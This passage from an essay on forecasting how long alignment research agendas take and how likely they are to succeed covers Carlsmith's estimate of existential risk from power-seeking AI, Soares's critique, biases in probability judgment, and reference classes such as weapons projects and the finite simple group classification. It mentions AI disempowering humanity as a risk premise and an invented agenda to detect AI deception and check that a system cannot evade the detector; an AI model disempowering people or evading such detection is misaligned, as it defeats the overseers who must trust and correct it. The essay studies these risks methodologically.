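| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The third premise is about how hard alignment is. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to give an AI system exactly the right goals, but he gave the premise only a 40% chance because developers might not need to. They could limit what a system can do, watch it closely, or find most of the dangerous tendencies in testing.

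Carlsmith warned that, with this method, it can be hard to imagine that earlier premises are true, using many premises can affect the estimate, and a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. He would have added a percentage point or two for that last possibility. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. But he also thought that using very few premises was risky, because it could hide how many things have to go wrong.

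#### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of MIRI thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that people who try to seem reasonably uncertain give each premise a probability of about 50%. The product of n such probabilities tends toward 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate falls between the two, so Soares worried that it came mostly from the method.

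Carlsmith had also written a version with three premises, which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. They multiply to 4.6%, almost the same as his result with six premises. If the number of premises had determined his answer, the shorter version should have given a much higher one. But he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across versions, and said he was too used to the six premises for this to be much of a test.

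Soares tested himself in the same way. His quick probabilities for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then assigned probabilities to all six premises and got 69%. He had expected the longer version to give a lower result, and took the gap as a sign that he was still not raising his later probabilities enough.

Carlsmith had included versions that described the good outcome, in which humanity avoids catastrophe, but Soares objected that these didn't help. Catastrophe still required every premise to be true, while any one false premise was enough for survival, so middling probabilities would favor survival. He suggested also listing things that must all go right. For example, he supposed that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). The chance of survival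 would then be 22.5%.

Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that all three conditions were necessary, because humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. He thought some claims do require many separate things to happen, and gave the example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. An estimator has to decide how closely a claim resembles this example. If one cause would make several premises true, that cause should itself be a premise.

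Soares and Carlsmith came closest to agreement on the fifth premise. Soares thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he thought the fourth premise made the fifth much more likely. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering a revision to reflect this link. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, but the six probabilities in the report still multiply to 5%.

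#### The other reviewers

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) collects assessments from Soares and eleven others, including philosophers and AI researchers. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares).

Ten of the reviewers gave probabilities for both the third premise, on how hard alignment is, and the fifth, on disempowerment. The five who gave the third premise at least 65% gave the fifth 76% on average, while the other five gave the fifth 35% on average. Reviewers estimated the fifth premise on the assumption that alignment was hard, so their disagreement about the third premise should not by itself have made them disagree about the fifth. A broader outlook, such as distrust of society's ability to respond to danger, may have influenced both estimates. If alignment turned out to be hard, that would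 be some evidence for the outlook of the reviewers who expected it, and the others would have reason to raise their estimates for the fifth premise. With only ten reviewers, this pattern could be partly chance.

The superforecasters expected alignment to be harder than Carlsmith did, but thought the later steps were much less likely. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports that their median for the whole question was 1%, while their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%. This gap doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent, because a group's median overall estimate can differ from the product of its medians for each premise. Nobody will know for decades whether the superforecasters' estimate or Carlsmith's was better. Carlsmith became somewhat less confident in his own view, but the arguments in the reviews he had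 read did not persuade him.

### Equal shares for everything on the list

The probabilities people assign also depend on which possibilities are listed. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people tend to lean toward giving each listed possibility the same probability. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know. The resulting bias is called partition dependence.

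The way a question divides the possibilities can affect the probability people give. If someone asks whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, the possible answers seem to be yes and no, and an equal split gives Sunday a 50% chance. If they ask which day will be hottest, there are seven possible answers, and an equal split gives Sunday 14%. Fox and Rottenstreich found in 2003 that people's answers leaned toward whichever figure the wording suggested. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the effect but found that it depended on context more than expected.

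*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a simple model in which the judged probability is a weighted mix of the evidence for an event and an equal share. With n events on the list, it can be written as:

judged probability = w × (probability the evidence supports) + (1 − w) × 1/n

If an estimator's evidence supports a 30% chance that an agenda will succeed and w is 0.7, the estimator will say 36% when the only options listed are "success" and "failure". If the list divides failure into four kinds, the estimate for success drops to 27%. If it divides success into four kinds instead, the estimates for those kinds add up to 45%. The evidence is the same in all three cases. Support theory also predicts shifts in these directions, but it attributes them to the different evidence that each description brings to mind.

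Researchers will either solve a subproblem or not, so this bias pulls the estimated chance of success toward 50%. This could be one cause of the middling probabilities that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. But the bias lowers the estimate for the whole agenda only when the parts are likely to succeed. With w still at 0.7, six subproblems that each deserve 90% would each get 78%, and the overall estimate would fall from 53% to 23%. Three hard subproblems that each deserve 20% would each get 29%, and the overall estimate would rise from 0.8% to 2.4%. Multiplying middling probabilities will therefore make an agenda look too promising if most of its subproblems are unlikely to be solved.

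Giving a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same bias when people gave a lower and an upper probability. In the experiments in *Partition-Edit-Count*, small changes in wording and in the grouping of events also changed people's answers to conditional probability problems.

### Forecasts by research managers

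Companies that develop new products have long asked their staff to estimate the probability that a project will succeed. Meadows and Marquis (1968), in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, compared such forecasts with what happened. They had data on 144 projects from five industrial laboratories. Two of the laboratories had estimated the chance of technical success before deciding whether to fund a project.

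One of the two laboratories belonged to a chemical company. Meadows and Marquis grouped its projects by their stated probability of technical success and checked what share of each group had succeeded. The forecasts did not usefully separate the projects that succeeded from those that failed. The laboratory's forecasts of commercial success, which assumed technical success, did not either, though Meadows and Marquis could check only 20 of them. At the other laboratory, which belonged to an equipment manufacturer, Edwin Mansfield and Richard Brandenburg had found in 1966 that projects with higher stated chances succeeded more often, but that the relationship was "too weak to permit very accurate predictions".

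These results are a reason to doubt estimates that give one subproblem a 60% chance of success and another 40%. The managers may still have known something, because the forecasts came only from projects that the companies had gone on to fund, and managers had probably rejected the ones they thought hopeless. Ranking the remaining projects is harder than telling good ones from bad. Meadows and Marquis emphasize that a forecast can also affect the result, because managers use it to decide how much money and staff a project gets.

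A later article, *Calling the shots in R&D* (Balthasar, 1978), was more favorable. It includes a study of the Swiss company Sandoz and concludes that subjective probabilities reliably estimate potential success five to ten years ahead. Both conclusions could be correct. If a company gives each of 50 projects a 40% chance and 20 succeed, its forecasts were right on average but useless for telling which projects would succeed. An alignment funder with many small projects might benefit from forecasts like these, but someone estimating the difficulty of one agenda with five necessary subproblems needs to know how likely those particular five are to be solved.

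Rubenstein and Schröder (1977), in *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects*, found that the probability of success people gave a project depended on their relationship to it. The people who know an alignment subproblem best are usually those working on it, so it would be sensible to ask someone outside the agenda as well and compare the answers.

### Comparing the product with a direct estimate

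An estimator can check for several of these errors before the outcome is known. The simplest check is to estimate the probability that the whole agenda will succeed before splitting it, then compare that estimate with the product of the parts' probabilities. People who multiply first tend to repeat the product as their overall estimate. Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises, and eight of them had overall estimates within a percentage point of the product. The exception was the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern. His overall estimate was 65%, while his premises multiply to 44%. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their product differed from the probability they would have given directly, but only after they had judged the premises.

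Researchers can also estimate the subproblems in a different order, since the chain rule should give the same overall probability whichever comes first. Suppose a researcher gives ARC a 40% chance of finding explanations automatically and, if it does, a 50% chance of making them work on real data. The product is 20%. The same researcher then starts with real data, gives ARC a 30% chance of success there, and says that in that case it would almost certainly have found explanations automatically. The product is now nearly 30%. The estimates are inconsistent, so the researcher has to decide which to change.

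Splitting the agenda differently is a looser test, because the new parts may not cover exactly the same things. Soares got his 77% and 69% from this kind of test. It also helps to list everything that would have to go wrong for the agenda to fail, alongside the list of what has to go right.

If someone has published only a total, readers can calculate the average chance it implies for each part. ARC's director Paul Christiano gave a 10% chance of solving three necessary subproblems, which implies an average of about 46% for each, given success on the earlier ones. A reader who thinks 46% is too high for the hardest part has to believe that the others are easier or that the total is too optimistic.

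When the product of the parts' probabilities is lower than the direct estimate, the estimator may not have fully assumed that the earlier parts succeeded when estimating the later ones, or may have counted an optional part as necessary. The direct estimate could also be too high because the estimator hadn't thought of one of the parts before listing them. To find out, the estimator can check which single probability would have to change to close the gap, and whether there is any reason to change it other than to make the two estimates match.

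## Combining the parts into one estimate

Once an estimator has a duration and a probability for each subproblem, the remaining arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Adding up typical durations usually gives a finishing date that is too early, and lowering every probability slightly out of caution can halve the overall chance of success.

The calculations below use invented numbers for an invented agenda on detecting deception in AI systems. Its researchers have to define deception precisely, find a way to measure it inside a neural network, make the measurement work on large models, and show that a system can't learn to evade it. An AI company must then agree to use the method. Agreeing would take almost no time, but the company might refuse.

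### Subproblems in sequence

Suppose the researchers must solve the four subproblems one after another, and each has a median duration of two years. Suppose also that the durations are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. A subproblem is then as likely to take more than four years (twice the median) as less than one (half the median). If sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 0.8, a subproblem has an 80% chance of taking between 0.7 and 5.6 years.

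The medians add up to 8 years, but the researchers have only about a 31% chance of finishing by then. A subproblem can finish at most two years ahead of its median, but it can finish ten years behind it. Because of this skew, a long overrun on one subproblem often outweighs the time saved on the others. The mean duration, which is the average over many such subproblems, takes the long overruns into account:

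mean = median × e^(sigma²/2) = 2 × e^0.32 ≈ 2.75 years

The mean of a total always equals the sum of its parts' means, so the expected total is about 11 years. Medians don't generally add up this way, and neither do "most likely" durations, which mark the peak of the probability curve.

| Figure used for each subproblem | One subproblem (years) | Four added up (years) | Chance of finishing all four by then |
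|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely duration | 1.05 | 4.2 | about 2% |
| Median | 2 | 8 | about 31% |
| Mean | 2.75 | 11 | about 60% |

Replacing medians with means corrects a bias without requiring new information about the research. But the size of the correction depends on sigma, and people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, as the software teams did. If sigma were really 1.2, the expected total would be about 16 years, even with the same medians. So someone who gives ranges that are too narrow will also underestimate the expected total.

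### Subproblems in parallel

If four teams work on the four subproblems at the same time, the agenda is finished when the slowest team finishes. Each team has a 50% chance of finishing by year 2, so if their durations are independent, the chance that all four finish by then is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16. The median time to finish the agenda is about 4.4 years, when each team has an 84% chance of having finished, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. With eight teams and eight such subproblems, the median would be about 6 years.

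Someone who assumes that four two-year projects run in parallel will take two years is therefore too optimistic by a factor of more than two. The estimate would be too optimistic even if the durations weren't skewed, because any four independent projects, each with a median duration of two years, have a 1 in 16 chance of all finishing by year 2.

Most agendas combine sequential and parallel work. If the researchers could work on the second and third subproblems at the same time, after the first and before the fourth, the expected total would fall from 11 years to about 9.4. They would save about 1.6 years rather than the 2.75 that one subproblem takes on average, because they would still have to wait for the slower of the two.

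### Shared causes of delay

The durations also have a spread. Each subproblem has a standard deviation, s, of about 2.6 years. For n subproblems with the same standard deviation, the spread of the total is:

standard deviation of the total = s × √(n + n(n − 1)r)

In this formula, r is the correlation between any two durations, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the four subproblems are independent, quick progress on one often offsets a delay in another, and the standard deviation of the total is 5.2 years. If the four durations always rise and fall together, delays are not offset and the standard deviation is 10.4 years. The expected total is 11 years in both cases, but the chance of needing more than 20 years rises from about 6% to 13%.

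The subproblems in one agenda usually share some causes of delay. The same few people may work on all of them and depend on the same grant and computing time. Two subproblems may need the same missing idea. A wrong assumption about how future AI systems will work could slow down every part. Other shared factors, such as better AI research tools, save time. The true spread for an agenda like this one is therefore probably between the two figures.

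When the work runs in parallel, shared causes shorten the median time to finish. If all four durations are perfectly correlated, every team finishes at the same time, and the median is 2 years instead of 4.4. Assuming independence when the durations share causes would therefore make the estimated range too narrow for work in sequence and the median too long for work in parallel.

### Necessary steps and alternative routes

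The invented agenda succeeds only if the researchers solve all four subproblems and the company then uses the method. Suppose each of these five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones succeed. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the estimator has overlooked a sixth necessary step with a 60% chance of succeeding if the first five do, the true chance is 20%.

A second route improves the odds. Researchers might try to detect deception from a system's behavior rather than from its internal workings, and this route might also have five steps at 80% each. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.67 × 0.67), or 55%. But both routes need the company's agreement. To allow for a shared step, the estimator calculates the chance that at least one route gets through its other four steps, then multiplies by the chance of the shared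 one:

0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)²) ≈ 52%

| Steps that both routes share | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| One | 52% |
| Three | 45% |
| All five | 33% |

All the routes need the company to agree, but this shared step makes little difference here because the company is likely to agree. If it had only a 30% chance of agreeing, adding more routes could not raise the overall chance of success above 30%.

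Small changes to every probability compound into a large change in the combined estimate. An estimator who lowers each of five steps from 80% to 70% to be safe reduces the overall chance from 33% to 17%. This is justified only if there is evidence of bias, such as a record in which steps rated at 80% succeeded 70% of the time. Otherwise the estimator is applying the same caution five times. It is better to multiply the unadjusted probabilities and then make one visible adjustment to the result.

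Errors grow less when durations are added than when probabilities are multiplied. If an estimator makes each of four durations 20% too short, the total is also 20% too short. If the estimator makes each of five probabilities 20% too high, the product is about 2.5 times too high. MacGregor and Armstrong warned about this compounding, which is hard to avoid because errors are often correlated. *Combining Forecasts*, a review of studies on averaging several forecasts, says that forecasts are "almost always positively correlated and often highly so". The review covers separate forecasts rather than the parts of one, but one person's judgments of five related steps are probably at least as correlated.

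### When splitting reduces random error

The spreads above describe uncertainty about the research. An estimator's judgments also contain random error, and would come out somewhat differently if the estimator made them again next week. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out when splitting reduces this error. In their method, the estimator doesn't multiply the chances of successive steps. The estimator divides the future into n scenarios, B₁ to Bₙ, exactly one of which will happen, and judges the chance of the event A in each:

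P(A) = P(A | B₁) × P(B₁) + … + P(A | Bₙ) × P(Bₙ)

The combined estimate is an average of the chances in each scenario, weighted by how likely each scenario is. Ravinder and colleagues treated every judgment as a true value plus a random error, and calculated the error of the combined estimate from the errors of the parts and the correlations between them. As Cho (1992) reports in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, they concluded that splitting can reduce error considerably, especially when people can judge the parts more precisely than the whole, and that adding parts helps only up to a point.

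Suppose someone's direct judgment of an agenda's chance of success has a random error of about 10 percentage points. The same person then judges the chance of success in each of four equally likely scenarios, again with errors of 10 points. The average of the four judgments has an error of 5 points if their errors are independent, but still 10 points if the errors are perfectly correlated.

Errors in the scenarios' own probabilities matter too. Suppose the invented agenda has a 90% chance of success if deception leaves a measurable trace in a network, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the estimator thinks a trace is 50% likely, the overall estimate is 50%. An error of 20 points in the probability of a trace changes that estimate by 16 points, which is more than the direct judgment's typical error. Splitting on the question that matters most therefore works only if someone can judge that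 question fairly well. Andradòttir and Bier (1998) modeled the choice of scenarios in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*. They found that when people can judge the scenarios' probabilities reasonably precisely, choosing scenarios is very similar to dividing a population into groups for a survey, where it helps if the groups differ from one another and the members of each are alike.

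This method has experimental support. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. Answers calculated from conditional probabilities were more accurate than direct answers, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The paper's explanation is that averaging cancels some random error and makes extreme judgments more moderate.

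That result doesn't carry over to multiplying the probabilities of necessary steps. A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs, while a product of probabilities is usually lower than any of them. Multiplying also increases random error. If each judgment has an independent error of 10% of its value, the sum of four equal durations has an error of 5%, but the product of five probabilities has an error of about 23%. Multiplying five steps therefore improves precision only if the estimator can judge each step more than twice as precisely, in relative terms, as the whole.

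### How many parts to use

When the total is a sum, splitting it into more parts reduces the random error, as long as the estimator judges each part as precisely as before. But further splitting soon stops helping if the errors tend to go in the same direction. The table assumes equal parts, each judged with a random error of 40%.

| Number of parts | Error of the total if errors are independent | Error of the total if errors have a correlation of 0.3 |
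|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 28% |
| 12 | 12% | 24% |
| 48 | 6% | 22% |

With the correlated errors, going from 4 parts to 12 reduces the total's error by only four percentage points. If the 12 smaller parts were harder to judge, with an error of 50% each, the total would have an error of 30%, which is worse than with 4 parts.

Cho found similar diminishing returns in an experiment where people rated six hypothetical jobs twice, two weeks apart. They used four levels of detail, from a single overall rating to ratings on twelve specific attributes. The two sets of scores were closer when the ratings were more detailed, though each increase in detail helped less than the one before. But people's rankings of the jobs did not become significantly more consistent. A funder who uses detailed scores to choose between agendas might therefore get steadier scores without getting a steadier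 ranking. Because preferences among jobs have no correct answer, the experiment could measure noise but not bias.

The theory gives no single best number of parts. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) criticizes earlier analyses for assuming that people judge each part equally well however many there are. Under more realistic assumptions, splitting is worthwhile for any number of parts in some cases, never worthwhile in others, and worthwhile only near the best number in a third group. Mosleh and Bier give examples in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (1992) where a poor choice here leads to significant inaccuracy. For rating options, Cho quotes a rule of thumb from the psychologist Ward Edwards that eight dimensions are plenty and fifteen too many.

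For an agenda, it makes sense to stop when nobody could judge the new parts better than the part they came from.

### An allowance for unlisted parts

All of this theory assumes that the list of parts is right. Cho describes Mosleh and Bier's distinction between errors in judging the parts and errors in the model itself, such as leaving out an important part or ignoring a dependency. More precise judgments can't fix errors in the model, so the estimator has to allow for missing parts separately.

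The best basis for an allowance is a comparison of earlier lists with what the work turned out to require. Suppose half of a group's earlier lists lacked one necessary subproblem, and that a missing subproblem typically takes as long as a listed one and has a 60% chance of being solved. The expected total rises by half of 2.75 years, from 11 to 12.4. The chance of success is multiplied by:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8

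This lowers it from 33% to 26%.

Lists can also omit ways to succeed. If there is a 10% chance that some unlisted route would work when the listed one fails, the overall chance goes back up to 34%. An estimator who allows only for unlisted obstacles will overestimate the agenda's difficulty.

Adding an allowance for missing subproblems corrects a bias in the estimate if the allowance is based on a record of what earlier lists left out. An allowance based only on a hunch will probably be too small, since even experienced mechanics gave too little weight to "all other problems" when branches were missing from their fault tree. Few alignment groups have such a record yet. The Alignment Research Center's list gained a necessary part between 2024 and 2026, but one list isn't enough to set an allowance for others.

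### Simulating the total

The formulas become unwieldy when an agenda has subproblems of different sizes, some in sequence and some in parallel. A simulation handles this with repeated random draws, which a spreadsheet can do:

1. For each subproblem, draw a random number z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calculate its duration as 2 × e^(0.8z).
2. Add the durations of subproblems in sequence, and take the longest of any in parallel.
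3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the totals. The 5,000th is approximately the median, and the 1,000th and 9,000th mark an 80% range.

To include shared causes of delay, the estimator draws one extra number for the whole agenda in each run and mixes it into every subproblem's z. With equal weights, z = √0.5 × (shared number) + √0.5 × (the subproblem's own number). The results for the four subproblems in sequence would be roughly as follows.

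| Causes of delay | Mean (years) | Median (years) | 80% range (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 11 | 10 | 6 to 18 | 5.2 |
| Half shared | 11 | 9 | 4 to 20 | 7.8 |
| All shared | 11 | 8 | 3 to 22 | 10.4 |

The medians add up to the median of the total only in the last row, where the subproblems all run late or early together.

A simulation can also estimate the chance of success by a deadline. The estimator draws whether each of the five steps succeeds in each run, then calculates the share of runs that succeed before the deadline. With separate causes of delay and no allowance for missing parts, the invented agenda has a 33% chance of ever succeeding and, if it succeeds, about an even chance of finishing within ten years. Its chance of success by year 10 is therefore about 17%.

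A simulation avoids the mistakes of adding medians and forgetting the slowest team, but otherwise it only reflects the uncertainty the estimator put in. If each median should have been three years instead of two, every result would be a third too low, and more runs would not correct the error.

The model's structure can also be wrong. In *Primer on Medical Decision Analysis*, Krahn, Naglie and colleagues advise analysts on finding structural and programming errors in their models. Two quick tests would catch many errors in this simulation. With sigma set to zero, the total should be exactly 8 years, and with every step's chance of success set to 100%, every run should succeed.

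### Which part matters most

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the estimate changes. For a chance of success, the estimator can set each step's probability to 100% in turn. With five steps at 80% and a sixth at 60%, the overall chance is 20%. Making one of the 80% steps certain raises it to 25%, while making the 60% step certain raises it to 33%. Because making the least likely step certain raises the overall chance most, that step is usually the one to investigate first, if it is easy to test.

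The width of a subproblem's range often matters more than its median duration. Suppose the fourth subproblem keeps its median of two years but has a sigma of 1.2, because nobody has tried anything like it. Its 80% range is then 0.4 to 9.3 years. It makes up only a quarter of the sum of the medians, but if the durations are independent, it accounts for about 73% of the total's variance (the squared standard deviation). Refining the other three estimates would therefore hardly narrow the agenda's range.

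The time saved by speeding up one subproblem also depends on whether the subproblems are tackled in sequence or in parallel. In the original agenda, with four identical subproblems in sequence, a tool that halved the time for one of them would save 1.4 years on average. With all four in parallel, it would reduce the median time to finish only from 4.4 years to 4.0, because another team would usually be the slowest.

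An estimator can also work backward from a decision. Suppose a funder would support the agenda only if it had at least a 25% chance of success. If each of its five steps is at 80%, one step could fall to 61% before the decision changed. Two researchers who put that step at 70% and 85% don't need to settle their disagreement for this funder, but they would if one of them put it at 40%. Sensitivity analysis helps the estimator decide which inputs to check most carefully, though it doesn't correct a bias in any of them. The estimator should also vary the assumptions about shared causes and missing parts, because these can change the answer as much as any single step.

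## Checking the total against past research programmes

Comparing the total with how long similar work took can reveal that an estimator was too optimistic about every subproblem, because those past durations don't depend on the list of subproblems or on anyone's estimates for them.

Reference-class forecasting, which turns the outside view into a procedure, has four steps:

1. Choose a set of past projects that resemble the agenda.
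2. Find out how they turned out, including how many failed.
3. Judge where the agenda belongs among them, for example among the easier ones.
4. Move that judgment part of the way back toward the average, because people are only partly able to tell in advance which projects will be easy.

When Kahneman asked Seymour Fox about similar textbook teams, Fox did the first three steps from memory. For an alignment agenda, the reference class usually has to come from another field.

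### Weapons projects

In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962), Marshall and Meckling of the RAND Corporation examined 22 American projects to develop fighters, bombers, cargo and tanker aircraft, and missiles. For each project, they divided the latest available estimate of production cost by the earliest. Two analysts separately adjusted these ratios for inflation and for changes in the number built. Technical experts rated how large an advance each project had attempted.

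| Technical advance attempted | Projects | Average cost ratio, first analyst | Average cost ratio, second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| All | 22 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The averages for large advances describe almost none of the ten projects. Four cost about what the first estimate had predicted, and the other six cost between 2.7 and 14.7 times as much. In three of the four accurate cases, the earliest surviving estimate dated from fairly late in the project, when people already knew more. When the experts rated the projects, they may also have known which ones had gone badly, and this could exaggerate the pattern.

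Marshall and Meckling had data on time for only ten of the projects, too few to group by degree of technical advance. Those ten took between 1.1 and 2.5 times as long as predicted, and 1.5 times on average.

Suppose a group expects its agenda to take six years. With an average overrun, it would take nine. But the group thinks its agenda is simpler than most and expects a ratio of only 1.1. The fourth step moves this back toward the average:

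adjusted ratio = 1.5 + r × (1.1 − 1.5)

Here r is the correlation between such judgments and outcomes in earlier cases. The formula assumes that the judgments vary as much as the outcomes. If r is 0.3, the adjusted ratio is 1.38 and the agenda should take about 8.3 years. If r is 0, the group's opinion of its own agenda has no predictive value and the estimate stays at nine years. Nobody has measured r for alignment researchers. The chemical company's forecasts described earlier, which barely separated successful projects from failures, suggest it could be low.

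The estimators in this study made their early cost estimates by decomposition, pricing each component of the current design and adding up the prices. Marshall and Meckling believed that errors in pricing a fixed design were fairly small and that most of the overrun came from changes to the design. For example, a guidance system planned at a few hundred pounds might end up weighing a ton, or a program that had planned 15 test articles might need 45. They couldn't separate the two kinds of error in their data, so this is an informed opinion. If it also holds for alignment, a group will gain more from asking how much its list of subproblems is likely to change than from refining the estimate for each item.

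These ratios may not apply directly to an agenda, for several reasons. Military contractors had an incentive to promise low costs, since the government paid most of the overruns. The cost data include some canceled projects, but a delay can be measured only once a project enters service, so the ten ratios for time cover only successes. Marshall and Meckling also left out basic research, and wrote that their reason was not that it was less uncertain.

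When weapons projects went badly, the military usually accepted delays and higher costs but insisted on the promised performance. Alignment researchers could instead finish on time by settling for a weaker result. Their record would then look better than the weapons projects' unless they had written down beforehand what would count as a solution.

### Mathematical conjectures

Some subproblems are more like unsolved problems in mathematics than like missile development. AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which ones mathematicians had resolved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the time to resolution fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, an open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved in the next ten years, however long it has been open.

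The calculation includes conjectures that are still open, which is an advantage over the RAND data on time. It counts a problem open for 80 years as taking at least 80 years. But the sample contains only conjectures that people remember. A modest question that somebody answered within a month, or that everyone abandoned, probably has no Wikipedia page. This selection could make the half-life too short if mathematicians are more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, or too long if conjectures become famous because they are hard.

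### Two classes for one agenda

Suppose a group expects to spend two years proving a new theorem about neural networks and four years turning it into a tool that works on real ones. The group could reasonably compare its agenda with past development projects, because it has a plan, a budget and a product, or with past mathematical conjectures, because the tool depends on a statement that nobody has proved.

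With the first class, the six-year estimate becomes about nine years, and the data give no chance of failure because every project in the sample entered service. With the second, the median time to prove the theorem alone is 117 years, and the chance of proving it within nine years is about 5%. Averaging the two answers would make little sense because the main obstacle is delay in the first case and never finding a proof in the second.

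Splitting the agenda helps because each part can have its own reference class. The tool belongs with the development projects, which raises its estimate from four years to six. To finish the agenda within 15 years, the group must then prove the theorem in the first nine, so the agenda has about a 5% chance of meeting that deadline. This is much more pessimistic than the nine-year estimate that the development projects suggested for the whole agenda, and almost all of the difference comes from the theorem.

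Researchers can still dispute which class the theorem belongs to. The group chose a problem it thought it could solve, while Wikipedia's conjectures include many that generations of mathematicians failed to settle. If the half-life for problems like the group's is 10 years rather than 117, the chance of a proof within nine years rises from 5% to 46%. An estimator should therefore publish the result for each plausible class, along with the reason for preferring one. Researchers who disagree can then argue about whether the theorem resembles a famous conjecture, which is more useful than arguing about whether the agenda will take nine years.

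### Gorenstein's sixteen steps

Base rates show how much projects overran, but usually not why. Individual projects that had an explicit list of parts can help explain this, and one of the best documented is the classification of the finite simple groups. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups don't break down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers don't factor into smaller numbers. By the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of a few known families or is one of 26 exceptions.

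In Chicago in 1972, Daniel Gorenstein, a mathematician at Rutgers University, presented a 16-step plan for proving the classification of finite simple groups. He supposed that some simple group was missing from the known list, took the smallest such group and divided the possibilities into cases. Remmert and Waldecker write in *Big mathematics* that he noted which cases published work already covered, which were wide open, where he had an idea and where he expected difficulties. Contributors told them that the plan looked good but completely unrealistic at the time. Aschbacher (2016), one of the main contributors to the proof, writes in the memoir *Daniel Gorenstein* that some senior mathematicians considered the plan science fiction.

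Progress was much faster than the skeptics had expected. By 1976, Jon Alperin, one of the contributors, had written to a colleague that the work was effectively finished. Gorenstein was more careful about what remained. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Gorenstein (1978) told an international congress that the proof would cover at least 5,000 journal pages and that perhaps 80% of them existed. He expected mathematicians to finish the remaining cases of one major part within about a year.

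In a 1982 book, Gorenstein dated the completion of the whole proof to February 1981. An earlier draft gave August 1980, according to Habgood-Coote and Tanswell in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*. But one case, the "quasithin" groups, had no complete proof. An unpublished 800-page manuscript on it contained gaps, as Ronan explains in *The Classification*. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled the case in 2004, in two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages.

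Gorenstein's estimate that the classification of finite simple groups was 80% complete implied that about 1,000 pages were left to write, given the 4,000 that existed in 1978. The quasithin case alone took more than 1,000. By 1994, he and his coauthors put the total at between 10,000 and 15,000 pages, so the 4,000 pages were between 27% and 40% of it. The later figure may count some papers that the earlier one left out. Measuring progress as a percentage of pages requires knowing the final length.

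The list itself was mostly right. Aschbacher calls the plan remarkably close to the eventual proof in many respects, though not in every detail. For one large class of groups, Gorenstein had planned to switch from studying the prime 2 to studying 3, but mathematicians had to choose the second prime more carefully. Aschbacher also found shortcuts through many of the planned steps, so some of the list's errors made the work look longer than it was.

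The time estimates were wrong in both directions. Most of the cases went faster than the skeptics expected, but the last one took more than 20 years longer than the announcement implied. The underlying mistake was to count a part as solved before anyone had checked a complete proof of it. No detailed outline of the whole argument was available in 1981, and Aschbacher writes that the consensus emerged "as if by magic". More than 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof, so a shortage of people doesn't explain how the gap arose. But the announcement probably delayed the repair, because few people work on a problem they believe is solved.

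A second project shows that even rewriting known arguments can take far longer than expected. In the early 1980s, Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a series of books that would present the whole proof in one place. They once hoped to finish by 2010, but only six volumes had appeared by then. In 2018, Solomon wrote in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that he hoped the series would be finished by 2023 and expected it to run to twelve volumes. He thought that date depended most on a case that the plan for the books had assigned to Aschbacher and Smith. Their task was so large that they had solved the original quasithin problem without this added case, so neither project had covered it.

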